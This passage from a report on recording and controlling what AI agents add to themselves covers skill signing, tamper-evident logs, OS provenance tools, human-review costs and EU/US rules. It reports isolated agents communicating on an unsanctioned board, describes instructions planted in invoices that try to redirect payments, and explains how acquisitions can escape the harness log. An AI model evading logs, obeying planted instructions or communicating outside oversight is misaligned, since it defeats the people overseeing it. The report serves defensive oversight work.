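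Metere applied an analyser to a skill that downloads web pages and summarises them. The analyser found that the skill's script also saved the pages in a cache folder, which the manifest didn't mention. The skill's author could then declare the caching or remove it.

A signed attestation records the results, the digests of the evidence, and the versions of the tools that produced the evidence. The harness repeats the checks when it loads the skill, so it doesn't have to rely on the signer.

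Metere's released software is weaker than the method. By default, it scans scripts for text patterns, which can miss things that the analyser in the proof may catch. It also tries every sequence of calls one by one instead of using a solver. With three permissions, each call has four possibilities (one for each permission and one for a call outside the manifest), so 100 calls have 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible sequences. Metere considers this kind of search feasible for about eight calls, and relies on the harness to check longer sessions as they happen. An operator can plug in the stronger analyser and a solver, and should do so before treating the result as a proof.

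Even with a full proof, the model can disclose private information in an ordinary reply, which needs no permission, and a person can approve a call they should have refused. If the manifest allows a skill to read invoices and contact Ratehouse, the skill can send Ratehouse an account number as an amount without violating the manifest.

### Tests with and without the tool

None of this shows whether a tool helps, or how the agent behaves once it has the tool. For that, someone has to run the agent on the same tasks with and without it. NVIDIA already does this before it signs a skill. Metere's signed evidence suggests a way to record the results, and an in-toto statement could hold them. For the parsing script it might look like this, with an invented format and invented figures:

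```
subject
  parse_invoices.py            digest c41d...08
  invoice-helper/SKILL.md      digest 77ab...3c
  scantext 2.4.1               digest 9f2c...e1

predicateType:                 with-and-without test, version 1

tested with
  model:                       exact version
  harness:                     version and digest of its settings
  remote tools:                digest of Ratehouse's descriptions
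  permissions:                 invoice folder, Ratehouse's address

ordinary invoices:             200
  correct without the script:  160
  correct with the script:     187
  newly correct:               31
  newly wrong:                 4

planted instructions:          300 runs
  agent read them:             240
  agent followed them:         0

tests written by:              the company's security team
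valid until:                   any item above changes, or 31 December
```

The subject lists several artifacts because the result applies to them in combination. Newly wrong invoices have their own line because an average can hide them. For instance, SkillOpt's improvement in the bank was the net of 23 newly correct results and 10 newly wrong ones.

The record also needs to include the number of attacks the agent read, or an agent that does nothing will look secure. Even if n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1.25% for 240 runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 failure-free runs, so testing all 1,770 pairs of 60 tools to that standard would take about 531,000 runs.

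The tester should also repeat the run without the tool, to see how much the results vary even when nothing has changed. When Ban and colleagues ran Reflexion twice without notes, it chose a different move in 46.7% of the positions in the larger set. The tests need checking too. Li and Zhu found that 4 of the 16 automatic checks in their banking suite could accept a wrong result, and one of those accepted any result.

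### When the evidence expires

A change of model affects some of this evidence far more than the rest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Does it depend on the model version? | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission manifest | What the author says the tool needs | No | When the tool changes |
| Static analysis | The operations that the scanner found stay within the manifest | No, but it doesn't cover how a model reads the instructions | When any file or the manifest changes |
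| Formal proof | No action goes beyond the manifest, if the analyser and harness work correctly | No | When the scripts, manifest or harness change |
| With-and-without test | How this combination performed on these tasks | Yes | When the model, harness or any tool changes |

A formal proof still holds after a change of model because it assumes that the model may attempt anything, but a test result does not hold. A test result can also become invalid without anyone noticing if Ratehouse changes its code but keeps the same description. The overseer should therefore also set an end date for the test result, and a fairly early one if the agent relies on remote tools.

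Testing an agent also takes longer than the agent needs to acquire something new. The invoice agent added four things in an hour, so a test run after the first would have needed repeating three times before the spreadsheet was finished. A company could instead test a fixed set of tools for its routine work, and limit any agent that adds anything else to permissions that would be safe with an untested tool.

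## Who keeps the record, and can it be kept complete?

A company can restrict an agent that adds an untested tool only if the addition is detected. On Monday the manager's harness logged the agent's commands and its calls to Ratehouse, but an auditor could doubt that log because someone may have changed an entry or the agent may have acquired something the harness didn't log.

### Integrity and completeness

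A log has integrity if nobody has altered or removed an entry since the harness wrote it. It is complete if every acquisition has an entry.

Integrity is the easier property to provide. The harness can chain its entries together with a hash function H, so that each chain value depends on every entry so far:

c(n) = H(c(n − 1), entry n)

If the harness regularly signs the chain's latest value and sends it to another machine, anyone can recompute the chain and detect a change to an earlier entry. But if the agent also tried a second text-recognition package by a route the harness doesn't log, the chain would still verify, because the missing entry was never part of it.

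The record can be complete only if every acquisition passes through a point where the harness writes the entry before the new code or text can take effect. If the harness writes the entry afterwards, a crash in between can leave the acquisition unrecorded.

An auditor can also look for missing entries after the fact. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes comparing the agent's files before and after a session. The log passes if the changes found exactly match those it lists as approved and carried out. It fails if a change was made without an entry or if the log lists a change that never happened.

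For the invoice agent, this check would expose the second package if it was still there on Monday evening, but not if the agent had already removed it. The check compares only the operation and the file affected, so if a person approves a change to the payroll file and the agent writes the wrong salaries, the log still passes. It also doesn't detect an agent that only reads data and leaks it.

### Where to put the check

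A company can put an admission check in several places, and each covers only some of Monday's acquisitions.

| Place | What it can record | What it misses | What it would have caught on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill loader | The digest and declared permissions of each skill the harness loads | Skills that the agent opens as ordinary files, and anything a skill downloads later | The invoice skill |
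| Package proxy | The name, version and digest of each package | Code that doesn't come from a package registry | scantext and the packages it needs |
| Operating system | Programs that start, and files that programs open or write | Code on other people's servers, and what a text means to the model | scantext, the skill and the script, but only as files |
| Network boundary | Addresses, times and amounts of data, plus the contents if the company decrypts the traffic | Anything the agent makes itself | The connections to Ratehouse, the registries and the layouts website |

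The network boundary covers the most acquisitions, since three of the four came from outside. But they are hard to recognise there because, without decryption, a download from a code-hosting site looks the same whether it contains a skill, a package or a picture.

The checks work better together. If the network boundary blocks everything except the package proxy, an approved source of skills and a short list of tool servers, anything from outside has to pass a check designed for its type. A loader like SIGIL's is reliable only with such a boundary. The boundary also has to separate agents from one another. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

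Even this arrangement leaves out the parsing script, which the agent wrote on its own machine. Only the harness and the operating system could have recorded its creation.

### Which program wrote this file?

Operating systems already have tools for tracking where files came from, built mainly to control what employees can run on company computers.

In Windows, a company can designate a managed installer, a program it trusts to install software. Microsoft's *Managed installer and ISG technical reference and troubleshooting guide* explains that Windows attaches an origin label to each file this installer writes. One value of the label means the installer wrote the file directly. Another, which Microsoft calls "child of child", means a program the installer installed created the file later. If the company's policy trusts the installer, Windows runs files with the first value but blocks "child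 of child" files unless another rule allows them.

This is close to what an overseer needs. If the IT department deploys the agent through a managed installer, the agent's own program gets the trusted label and any program the agent creates gets the other. But Microsoft says Windows labels only the applications that the company deploys after turning the feature on, so a program without a label may have come from the agent or may have been there for years.

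Santa, an open-source tool for Macs, handles files that a trusted program creates more leniently. Its strictest setting, Lockdown mode, blocks every program that no rule allows. Developers would then be unable to run programs they had just compiled, so an administrator can mark a compiler as trusted. North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization* describes what happens next:

1. The compiler finishes writing a file.
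2. Santa checks whether the file is a Mach-O binary, the Mac's format for compiled programs.
3. If so, Santa creates a rule that allows this program to run for six months, on this Mac only.

North Pole Security's *Transitive Allowlisting* points out that the rule has to name the last program that writes the file. This is usually a linker or a signing tool, so the record shows which tool finished the file but not whether a person or an agent started the build.

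A feature in version 2026.9 fills that gap for customers of the company's Workshop product. A rule can tag each run of Claude Code, and every program the run starts, with an identifier such as claude-code-4521-18734. An auditor could use the tag to find everything that ran in one session. If an overseer also marked the agent itself as a trusted compiler, Santa would allow every program the agent compiled without anyone checking it.

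Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) records what files contain rather than who made them. When a program first opens or runs a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) computes the file's digest and adds it to a list and to a hash chain, whose latest value is held in a security chip called a TPM. The chip can sign that value so that a verifier on another machine can check the list against it.

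IMA provides some completeness as well as integrity, because programs normally open files through the kernel. But it covers only the files that its policy selects, and the rules described in Linux kernel documentation (2008) can exclude some files. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, gives a sample audit log entry that includes the name of the program that opened the file (a text viewer) but not the program that created it.

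IMA can also block files from being opened if they fail a signature or digest check. If the overseer signs files with a private key kept on another machine, any edit by the agent will make the signature invalid. With plain digests, the agent's edits will pass under a common policy that updates the stored digest whenever a program finishes changing a file. Neither check detects changes made in memory after a program has opened the file.

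### Scripts and instructions

These tools work best with compiled programs, but the invoice agent wrote a Python script. To run parse_invoices.py, the operating system starts Python, which the company has approved, and Python reads the script like any other file. An old README for Santa says its developers chose to ignore scripts because many applications generate temporary ones, and nobody could list them all.

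Linux now has a way for an interpreter such as Python to check with the kernel whether a script may run. Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* describes two settings, both off by default. With the first on, the interpreter should refuse any script file that the kernel wouldn't allow to run. With the second on, it should also refuse commands that someone types in directly, which the documentation calls "much more difficult to check". Both settings depend on the interpreter's cooperation, since the kernel can't determine by itself whether Python is reading a file as code or as data.

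The second setting would hamper an agent, which does much of its work by typing short commands. An overseer could instead have the harness save the full text of every command, and require the agent to store longer scripts as files so that the harness can record their digests. IMA could record the script too if its policy covered files that programs read, but a policy that broad would also record every invoice.

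Instructions in the model's context, the text it takes as input, are even harder to register. The supplier layouts came from a website as ordinary text, and the notes in them became instructions only because the model followed them. No program started, and no file had to change. The harness can save all the text the model reads, but it can't identify which sentences gave the agent a new ability.

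The harness can at least record where each piece of text came from and use that record when the agent acts. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates trusted text, which comes from the user and the company, from external text, which the agent reads as it works. Anything the model writes after reading external text also counts as external. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The agent can take the amount from the invoice but has to take the recipient from the user.

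The same principle could apply to acquisitions. If the idea of installing a package came only from the layouts website, the harness would ask a person first. But the invoice agent starts by reading invoices, which are external, so nearly everything it writes afterwards counts as external too. A strict version of the rule would send almost all of Monday's acquisitions to the manager.

### Who checks the harness?

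Most of these records come from the harness, so the auditor also needs a reason to trust it. The harness should run under an account that the agent's commands can't use, and send each entry to a separate server that accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. The company, rather than the agent's vendor, should probably run that server, because the vendor may not want some mistakes recorded.

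The log server then has to verify that its entries come from the approved harness. It can do this with remote attestation, which an overseer could also use to check Ratehouse's program. The server compares the signed measurement of the harness and its settings with that of the approved version.

The company can help enforce this check by making access depend on it. Red Hat's *Who really built that* (2026) describes an experimental feature of SPIRE, a service that gives programs digital identities. With this feature, SPIRE would refuse an identity to any program running from an unsigned container image. If the package proxy and the approved tool servers accept only callers with an identity, a harness replaced with an unsigned copy will be unable to fetch anything from them. The company would notice that failure much sooner than it would notice a log with no new entries.

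Attestation shows which harness is running, but even an approved harness may not log everything. It may log the command that installed scantext but not the other packages the installer fetched. Metere's comparison of files with log entries is a useful second check because it doesn't depend on the log being complete.

### A trust schema for skills

The same paper, published in May 2026, sets out a full scheme for admitting skills. Each skill comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the permissions the skill needs (which Metere calls capabilities) and how thoroughly someone has verified it. The skill's verification level, one of four, determines when the harness must stop for approval before an irreversible action, such as sending an email or deleting a file from someone else's server.

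| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed permissions | Those outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a trial with agents that try to do damage | Those outside the list. The harness also stops the session if its log and the files disagree |
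| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within the list | The same as for tested skills |

Loading takes seven steps. For the invoice skill they would be:

1. The harness reads the manifest and rejects it if a required field is missing or an unknown one is present.
2. It looks up the signer in the company's list of trusted keys.
3. It checks the signature on the manifest and the skill's contents.
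4. It confirms that the signer may approve skills with this one's secrecy classification.
5. It confirms that the person running the agent has clearance for that classification.
6. It confirms that the signer has the authority to grant the verification level in the manifest. If the manifest gives no level, the skill counts as unverified.
7. It passes the list of permissions to the gate, the part of the harness that allows or blocks each action.

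If any step fails, the harness logs the failure and doesn't load the skill. A stranger's skill on ClawHub would fail at the second step, so the invoice agent couldn't use it until someone on the company's list signed it.

The harness completes all seven steps before it reads any outside material, so a hidden instruction on an invoice can't influence which skills load. The set of skills then stays fixed for the session, so an agent that discovers partway through that it needs an invoice skill has to wait for someone to restart it with that skill included.

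The agent can't freely edit its skills either. The harness treats any attempted edit as an irreversible action that needs approval. It logs the decision, even a refusal, with the skill's digests before and after. An approved edit produces a new skill, which someone must verify before the next session. Under this rule, a system like Memento-Skills could no longer rewrite a skill and retry the same task a minute later.

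The schema removes much of the convenience of self-extension, but it produces a nearly complete list of skills. It helps less with capabilities the agent acquires by other routes. The parsing script, for example, isn't a skill, so the gate would treat it only as a file the agent wrote and a program the agent started.

The levels also save less effort than the table suggests. Approvals drop sharply between "unverified" and "declared", and that drop depends on one signer's reading of the skill. Moving up to "tested" gives better evidence but doesn't reduce approvals further. Metere described the "formal" level as aspirational.

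This is one author's design, based on enclawed, a framework that shares its name with Metere's company. The experiments test less than the schema covers. In 27,000 simulated runs, Metere either left the log and files alone or planted one of four faults, such as a file change that bypassed the gate. Comparing the files with the log caught every fault and raised no false alarms. This is a sound test of the software, but the result is unsurprising because the comparison catches those four faults by definition.

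In the other experiment, language models from ten families wrote 9,724 messages, about half of them meant as attacks. An unprotected system blocked none of the attacks. The open-source framework blocked 76.3% of them with no false alarms, and a version with an extra monitor blocked 80.2%, with false alarms on 0.6% of legitimate messages. Metere attributes the misses to intended attacks that the models failed to make harmful. Neither experiment measured whether the levels reduce the number of approvals, or how skills behave once they have passed as "tested".

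### What human review would cost

A simpler rule would be for a person to approve every acquisition. A hypothetical company might have 200 agents that each make 15 acquisitions a day, and each review might take three minutes.

200 × 15 × 3 minutes = 9,000 minutes = 150 hours a day

If a reviewer can manage six hours of this a day, the company needs 25 of them.

Agent-written projects needed 37 packages on average, and a reviewer who had to approve that many at once in three minutes would have under five seconds for each.

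The reviewers would also struggle to stay alert. If one acquisition in 1,000 is harmful, the company faces three harmful ones a day. Each of the 25 reviewers handles 120 requests a day, so each would see a harmful one about once every eight working days, after nearly 1,000 harmless ones. Metere expects people with this kind of workload to approve everything automatically. The paper gives no figures to support this, but it seems likely.

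The company can reduce the work by reviewing each digest only once. If nine in ten acquisitions have already been reviewed, the remaining 300 take 15 hours. This helps most with popular packages and not at all with scripts the agent writes itself, which are nearly always new. An earlier approval also may not suit an agent with wider permissions.

### Automatic approval

Software can make most of the decisions instead. The simplest kind follows written rules that the company keeps in a file the model can't reach. The rules might approve any package that comes through the proxy and is more than a week old, and send every new tool server to a person. If they decide 14 of each agent's 15 daily acquisitions, the remaining 200 reviews take 10 hours. The rules also give the same result for the same request every time, so an auditor can check afterwards whether the harness applied them.

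A trained classifier can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it will make mistakes. Yan and colleagues report that PROVISO had F1 scores between 88 and 99 out of 100 on three benchmarks of malicious skills. F1 combines the share of malicious skills that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Such scores look worse when harmful acquisitions are rare. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 95 on a test with equal numbers of each. With 3,000 acquisitions a day, three of them harmful, it would flag about 150 harmless ones and usually all three harmful ones, so about 98% of the alarms would be false. Reviewing only the flagged items would still take people under eight hours a day instead of 150, but the classifier would miss a harmful acquisition about once a week.

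PROVISO has a further weakness when it judges a skill before installation. No user instruction describes the skill, so the system treats the purpose declared by the skill's author as trusted text. An honest description is a good standard for judging the rest of the skill, but a dishonest author can declare a purpose that fits the harmful part.

### Logging without blocking

An overseer who isn't ready to block anything can start by logging what a rule would have blocked. Santa's Monitor mode lets unknown programs run, while Lockdown mode stops them. Red Hat takes the same approach with agent cards, which agents use to describe themselves to other agents. In audit mode, its software checks the signature on each card and logs any failure, but the card still takes effect. Once a team is satisfied that its cards are signed correctly, it can switch to enforcement.

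Logging acquisitions for a month is a good way to replace the assumptions about review work with real numbers. The company would learn how many acquisitions its agents make, how many are repeats and how many its rules would have stopped. But logging offers no protection in the meantime, because a package can steal a password before anyone could read the log.

Exceptions can also outlast the trial. Even in enforcement mode, Red Hat's software accepts a card that has no signature, because older cards may predate the signing process. The check therefore verifies the integrity of signed cards but can't show that every card in use went through signing. A company that copies this approach should set a date after which a missing signature counts as a failure.

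### Apple's sealed servers

The strictest published design comes from Apple, whose Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the servers limit what can run:

- All code must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. A security chip loads the list, and nothing can change it while the server is running.
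- The server can't compile or inject new code, and it has no remote shell or debugging tools.
- Apple publishes the digests of all the code in a transparency log. It also promises to publish the software itself, within 90 days at most, so that researchers can inspect it.
- The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software matches a release in the log can read it.

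The list of software is complete because only software on the list can run. Its completeness doesn't depend on a harness detecting every addition or a reviewer keeping up.

The invoice agent couldn't do its job on such a server. It couldn't install scantext unless the operator had included it in the release. It couldn't send amounts to Ratehouse either, because Apple requires user data to stay on the servers that are processing the request. If the release included Python, the signed list would cover Python but not the parsing script or any other script that Python reads. To keep the list complete, the operator would have to leave out general-purpose interpreters, and the agent could no longer write tools.

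Apple's list also doesn't cover text, so a skill made only of instructions could arrive as part of the request with no entry in the transparency log. It would leave no trace, because Apple designed the servers to delete the user's data after each reply and gave them no general-purpose logging. This protects privacy very well, but an auditor could later identify every program that might have run without being able to tell what the model had read. An agent's overseer needs to know both, so a company that adopted this design would have to keep its own copy of the requests and replies.

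The design can work in data centers Apple doesn't own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that new workloads would run on Google Cloud, and Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model stays the same. Apple also had the accounting firm Ernst & Young examine its controls over how it sets up the servers, as Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) shows. Few companies will go that far for an office agent, but the principle that someone else should check the record keeper is easy to copy.

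A company could also seal only part of the system. The harness, the log and the admission checks rarely need to change, so they could run under rules like Apple's, while the agent works in a separate space with few permissions. When the agent requests a new tool, the harness would record the request, and the company would review it for the next day's release. The invoice agent would then have requested scantext on Monday and read the scans on Tuesday.

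## What do laws and standards require today?

As of December 2026, no EU law on AI or product security yet requires the accounts manager's company to record what an agent adds to itself, and the US guidance and industry standards are voluntary. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring this, but the relevant duties start in December 2027 at the earliest and won't cover an agent that only handles invoices.

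### Logs and documents under the EU AI Act

The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, listed in Annex I, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, listed in Annex III. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For example, neither annex lists turning invoices into a spreadsheet.

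An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk under the EU AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer that buys such a system and later adds a feature for analysing candidates' videos. An agent might instead find and load a video skill by itself, without anyone at the retailer adding it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on logs. High-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" for as long as they exist. The logs must help to identify situations that could lead to a substantial modification, the Act's term for a change big enough to need a new assessment. The rule doesn't mention new tools, and it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. But a log that left out the video skill could hardly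 help anyone to identify the modification it caused, so a regulator could reasonably read the rule as covering acquisitions. The retailer would have to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

The vendor must also write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. The Act requires this documentation to cover "relevant changes made by the provider" (here, the vendor), but the vendor did not load the video skill and may never learn of it.

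Bhardwaj reads Article 17 as a further duty to manage supply chain risks. That reading seems generous, since the article is about quality management and refers only to "security-of-supply related measures", which sounds more like keeping a component available than checking where it came from.

These duties have also been delayed, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The regulation also gives the bodies that assess AI systems a category that includes "Agentic AI". This helps to settle who is qualified to assess an agent, but not what the agent's logs must contain.

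Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that releases its hiring agent in November 2027 could argue that loading a new skill doesn't change the design, because the design always allowed new skills. If regulators accepted that argument, the agent could keep adding skills for years without falling under the rules.

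### Would a new tool count as a substantial modification?

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

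CERRE includes external tools and agent software among the additions that could affect compliance. It also gives a rule of thumb from EU product law that a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, or makes the product dangerous in a new way or to a greater degree, so that the product needs fresh safeguards. A better text-recognition package would probably count as routine, but the video skill probably wouldn't, because the agent would be judging candidates on material that nobody had tested it on.

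A change can matter even if it adds no ability. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists human oversight among the aspects of a high-risk system where a change can call for reassessment. If a hiring agent automatically approved the tools a skill lists, as Qwen Code does, just loading a skill could reduce human oversight.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats a substantially modified AI system as a new one, which needs a new conformity assessment. According to CERRE, the assessor need not repeat tests on parts that the modification doesn't affect. But even a short assessment would be impractical for an agent that adds four capabilities in an hour.

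Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and assessed them beforehand. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that adapt as they run, if the provider foresaw, tested and documented the behaviour.

This would work well for a short list. The vendor could assess 30 skills and let the agent load any of them. The vendor could also write that the agent "may load any skill from a public registry", but nobody could have assessed all of those skills. CERRE notes that foreseen changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. It also points out that vendors can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. Regulators should probably be suspicious of a broad definition backed by little testing.

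Small changes can also add up. In another of CERRE's examples, an update makes a hospital's system for predicting surgical risk more accurate. Two other systems use its scores, and one of them may now perform worse although nobody has changed it. No single system has undergone a substantial modification, but the risk to patients may have changed. The same problem arises when an agent acquires one tool after another, because each tool can be harmless by itself while the combination changes the risk.

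*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends versioning an agent's running state, and warns that a substantial modification otherwise becomes "unmeasurable by design". In practice, this means recording the capabilities an agent acquires, since nobody can compare the current agent with the one that passed the assessment without knowing what it has added.

### Who made the change?

Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider in law and takes on the provider's duties. The agent itself can't be the provider, because the definition covers only people and organisations. That leaves three candidates for the video skill:

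- The vendor designed an agent that can load skills, and may have advertised this.
- The retailer gave the agent access to a public registry and benefits from its work.
- The skill's author wrote the new instructions, but has probably never heard of the retailer.

The Act doesn't settle who is responsible. It seems natural to hold the vendor responsible if the agent loads skills by default, and the retailer if the retailer turned that feature on against the vendor's instructions. Holding a skill's author responsible would be hard to justify when anyone can download the skill for any purpose.

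The case is harder still if the agent was never meant for hiring. A company might give all its staff a general-purpose agent, which then starts ranking candidates for the HR department although no one deployed it for that. CERRE considers the Act's rule on changed purposes a poor fit here, because the rule depends on someone making a deliberate choice. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That would help to classify the agent, but not to decide who changed it.

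The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a tool or service for it. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so scantext wouldn't need one, but a commercial service like Ratehouse would. If an agent connects to such a service in the middle of a task without a written agreement in place, the agent's provider may be in breach. The 2026 regulation allows authorities to impose fines for breaching this duty.

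### Bills of materials under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software products, requires manufacturers to list a product's components in a bill of materials. The list must be in a common machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies". This duty applies from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting.

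If the invoice agent is a commercial product, its vendor will have to list the packages that come with it. The list wouldn't include Scantext, which the agent acquired later, or the skill or the script. The law covers remote services only if the manufacturer designed them or is responsible for them, so it doesn't cover Ratehouse. A vendor could comply fully and still have no record of anything the agent acquired on Monday.

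The definition of a substantial modification closely follows the one in the AI Act. For software updates, CERRE reports that the test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether the change introduces new ways to attack the product. A connection to an unknown currency server could well qualify. But a company that modifies someone else's product takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it puts the modified product on the market. The accounts manager's company only uses the agent, so it would not take on those duties.

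### US work on agents and government guidance

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how companies should identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another law requires it.

An identity would help the auditor link Monday's actions to one agent and to the manager it worked for. But the invoice agent would have kept the same identity all day while its abilities changed. To record self-extension, an identity scheme would have to include the agent's current tools, perhaps by tying the identity to a digest of the tool list and issuing a new identity whenever the list changes. SPIRE's experimental check on container images is similar, but it only covers the image that starts the program.

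Government guidance on bills of materials also focuses on releases. The US government's 2021 minimum elements for a software bill of materials call for a new one with each new build or release, but an agent that installs a package produces neither. In 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision of bills of materials for AI, which would also describe models and datasets. The vision creates no legal duty.

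### Agent Skills under new management

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the Agent Skills standard, including its name, logo, code repositories and website, to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and the foundation has promised on its blog a steering committee drawn from several companies.

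Under the new arrangement, a skill still needs only a name and a description. Anthropic has proposed a roadmap with versioned releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidance. Of these, the versioned releases may matter most for provenance. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation*, points out that the specification has had no version number, so a contract that requires skills to follow it can't refer to a fixed text.

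The programmer Simon Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" in December 2025. His example was the field for extra labels, where the only guidance is to choose names that are unlikely to clash. GitHub stores a skill's origin in this field under its own labels, but another installer could use different ones. A standard label for the origin would be an easy early improvement, although it would still be unsigned.

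The foundation also hosts MCP, so it now hosts the standards for both skills and remote tools. Agreeing on a common format for recording where skills and tools came from should be easier there than between separate companies.

### SLSA and the proposal for agent levels

SLSA version 1.2 has no levels for agents. Proposal 1594 in the project's issue tracker would add them. One obstacle is SLSA's principle that a new track is "a last resort" because every track makes the specification more complicated. A new track may be justified if it deals with threats unrelated to those in an existing track.

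Agents arguably meet that test. The Build Track already covers how the maintainers built scantext, and an agent's involvement doesn't change that. But SLSA says it does not directly address the choice of package, and neither track records who chose an artifact or what they had read beforehand. The first agent level could require a log of each acquisition. The second could require the harness to sign the log, and the third could require it to keep the log and the signing key inaccessible to the agent. These levels would follow the pattern of the Build Track, with the harness in place of the build service.

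SLSA also advises companies to focus on securing a few platforms and then check artifacts automatically. A harness is a sensible platform to secure, since every agent in a company may run on the same one. SLSA is voluntary, but a customer can require it in a contract, so agent levels could become binding on some vendors long before any law covers them.

### Formats and security advice

CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for bills of materials, but laws and contracts determine who must write one. Both formats now support AI models and datasets, and both can mark a bill of materials as describing a running system instead of a build. CycloneDX can also list a remote service with its address and the data it handles, so a CycloneDX file could include Ratehouse. The harness could write a bill of materials after each acquisition, but neither format requires it to.

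The most relevant advice comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security that also develops CycloneDX. In its list of the top ten risks for agents, published in December 2025, OWASP notes that agents assemble tools and instructions while they run. It recommends signing prompts and tool definitions, pinning them by digest, and rechecking signatures and digests while the agent runs. A company that followed this advice would have good records of packages, skills and the descriptions that remote tools provide.

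### Should the law require these records?

One argument for binding rules is that voluntary ones have achieved little. Most packages still have no provenance record, although the tools are free. Another is that a vendor has to build and maintain the log, while the benefit goes mostly to its customers, or to a supplier whose bank details have leaked. The evidence also can't be created later. An auditor can't recover the supplier layouts that the invoice agent read on Monday if no one recorded them at the time.

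The main objection to requiring provenance records by law is that the law could mandate formats that aren't ready. A law passed in 2026 might have required GitHub's record of a skill's origin, which an agent can edit, or NVIDIA's signature, which GitHub's installer breaks. Vendors would then keep producing the required record after better ones had appeared. The EU has already delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems while it waits for standards. Small vendors would find the paperwork hardest, and some would probably record whatever satisfied an inspector.

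This is a good argument against writing formats into law, but a weaker one against requiring a record at all. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a bill of materials without naming CycloneDX or SPDX, and lets the Commission specify the format later. A rule for agents could also leave the format for later and require the harness to log each acquisition when it happens, with its source, the time, who or what approved it, and a copy or digest where one exists. High-risk systems would be the obvious place to start, since they must already keep logs, and the Commission could do much of this through guidance on what those logs should contain.

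### Which routes each instrument reaches

| Instrument | What it asks someone to record | When | By whom | Routes it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Events relevant to risks and substantial modifications, plus technical documentation | Logs during use and documentation before release, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The provider builds in logging and writes the documentation; provider and deployer keep the logs they control | Possibly all four, if regulators treat acquisitions as relevant events |
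| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A bill of materials with at least the top-level dependencies | For products put on the market from 11 December 2027 | The manufacturer | Packages that come with the product, but none that the agent adds |
| NIST's work on agents | Nothing binding | Under development | Companies that choose to follow it | None directly; an identity shows which agent acted |
| US minimum elements for bills of materials | Components, suppliers and versions | At each new build or release | The software's supplier | Packages in the release |
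| Agent Skills specification | A name and description | When the author writes the skill | The skill's author | Skills, but not their origin |
| SLSA 1.2 | How an artifact was built and how its source changed | At each build or source revision | The build service and the source control system | Packages, and skills or server programs if someone builds them this way |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Whatever the writer chooses to include | At any time, including while a system runs | Anyone | Mainly packages; CycloneDX can also list remote services |
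| OWASP's advice on agents | Signatures and digests for components, prompts and tool definitions | Before loading and during operation | The company that builds or runs the agent | Packages, skills and the descriptions of remote tools |
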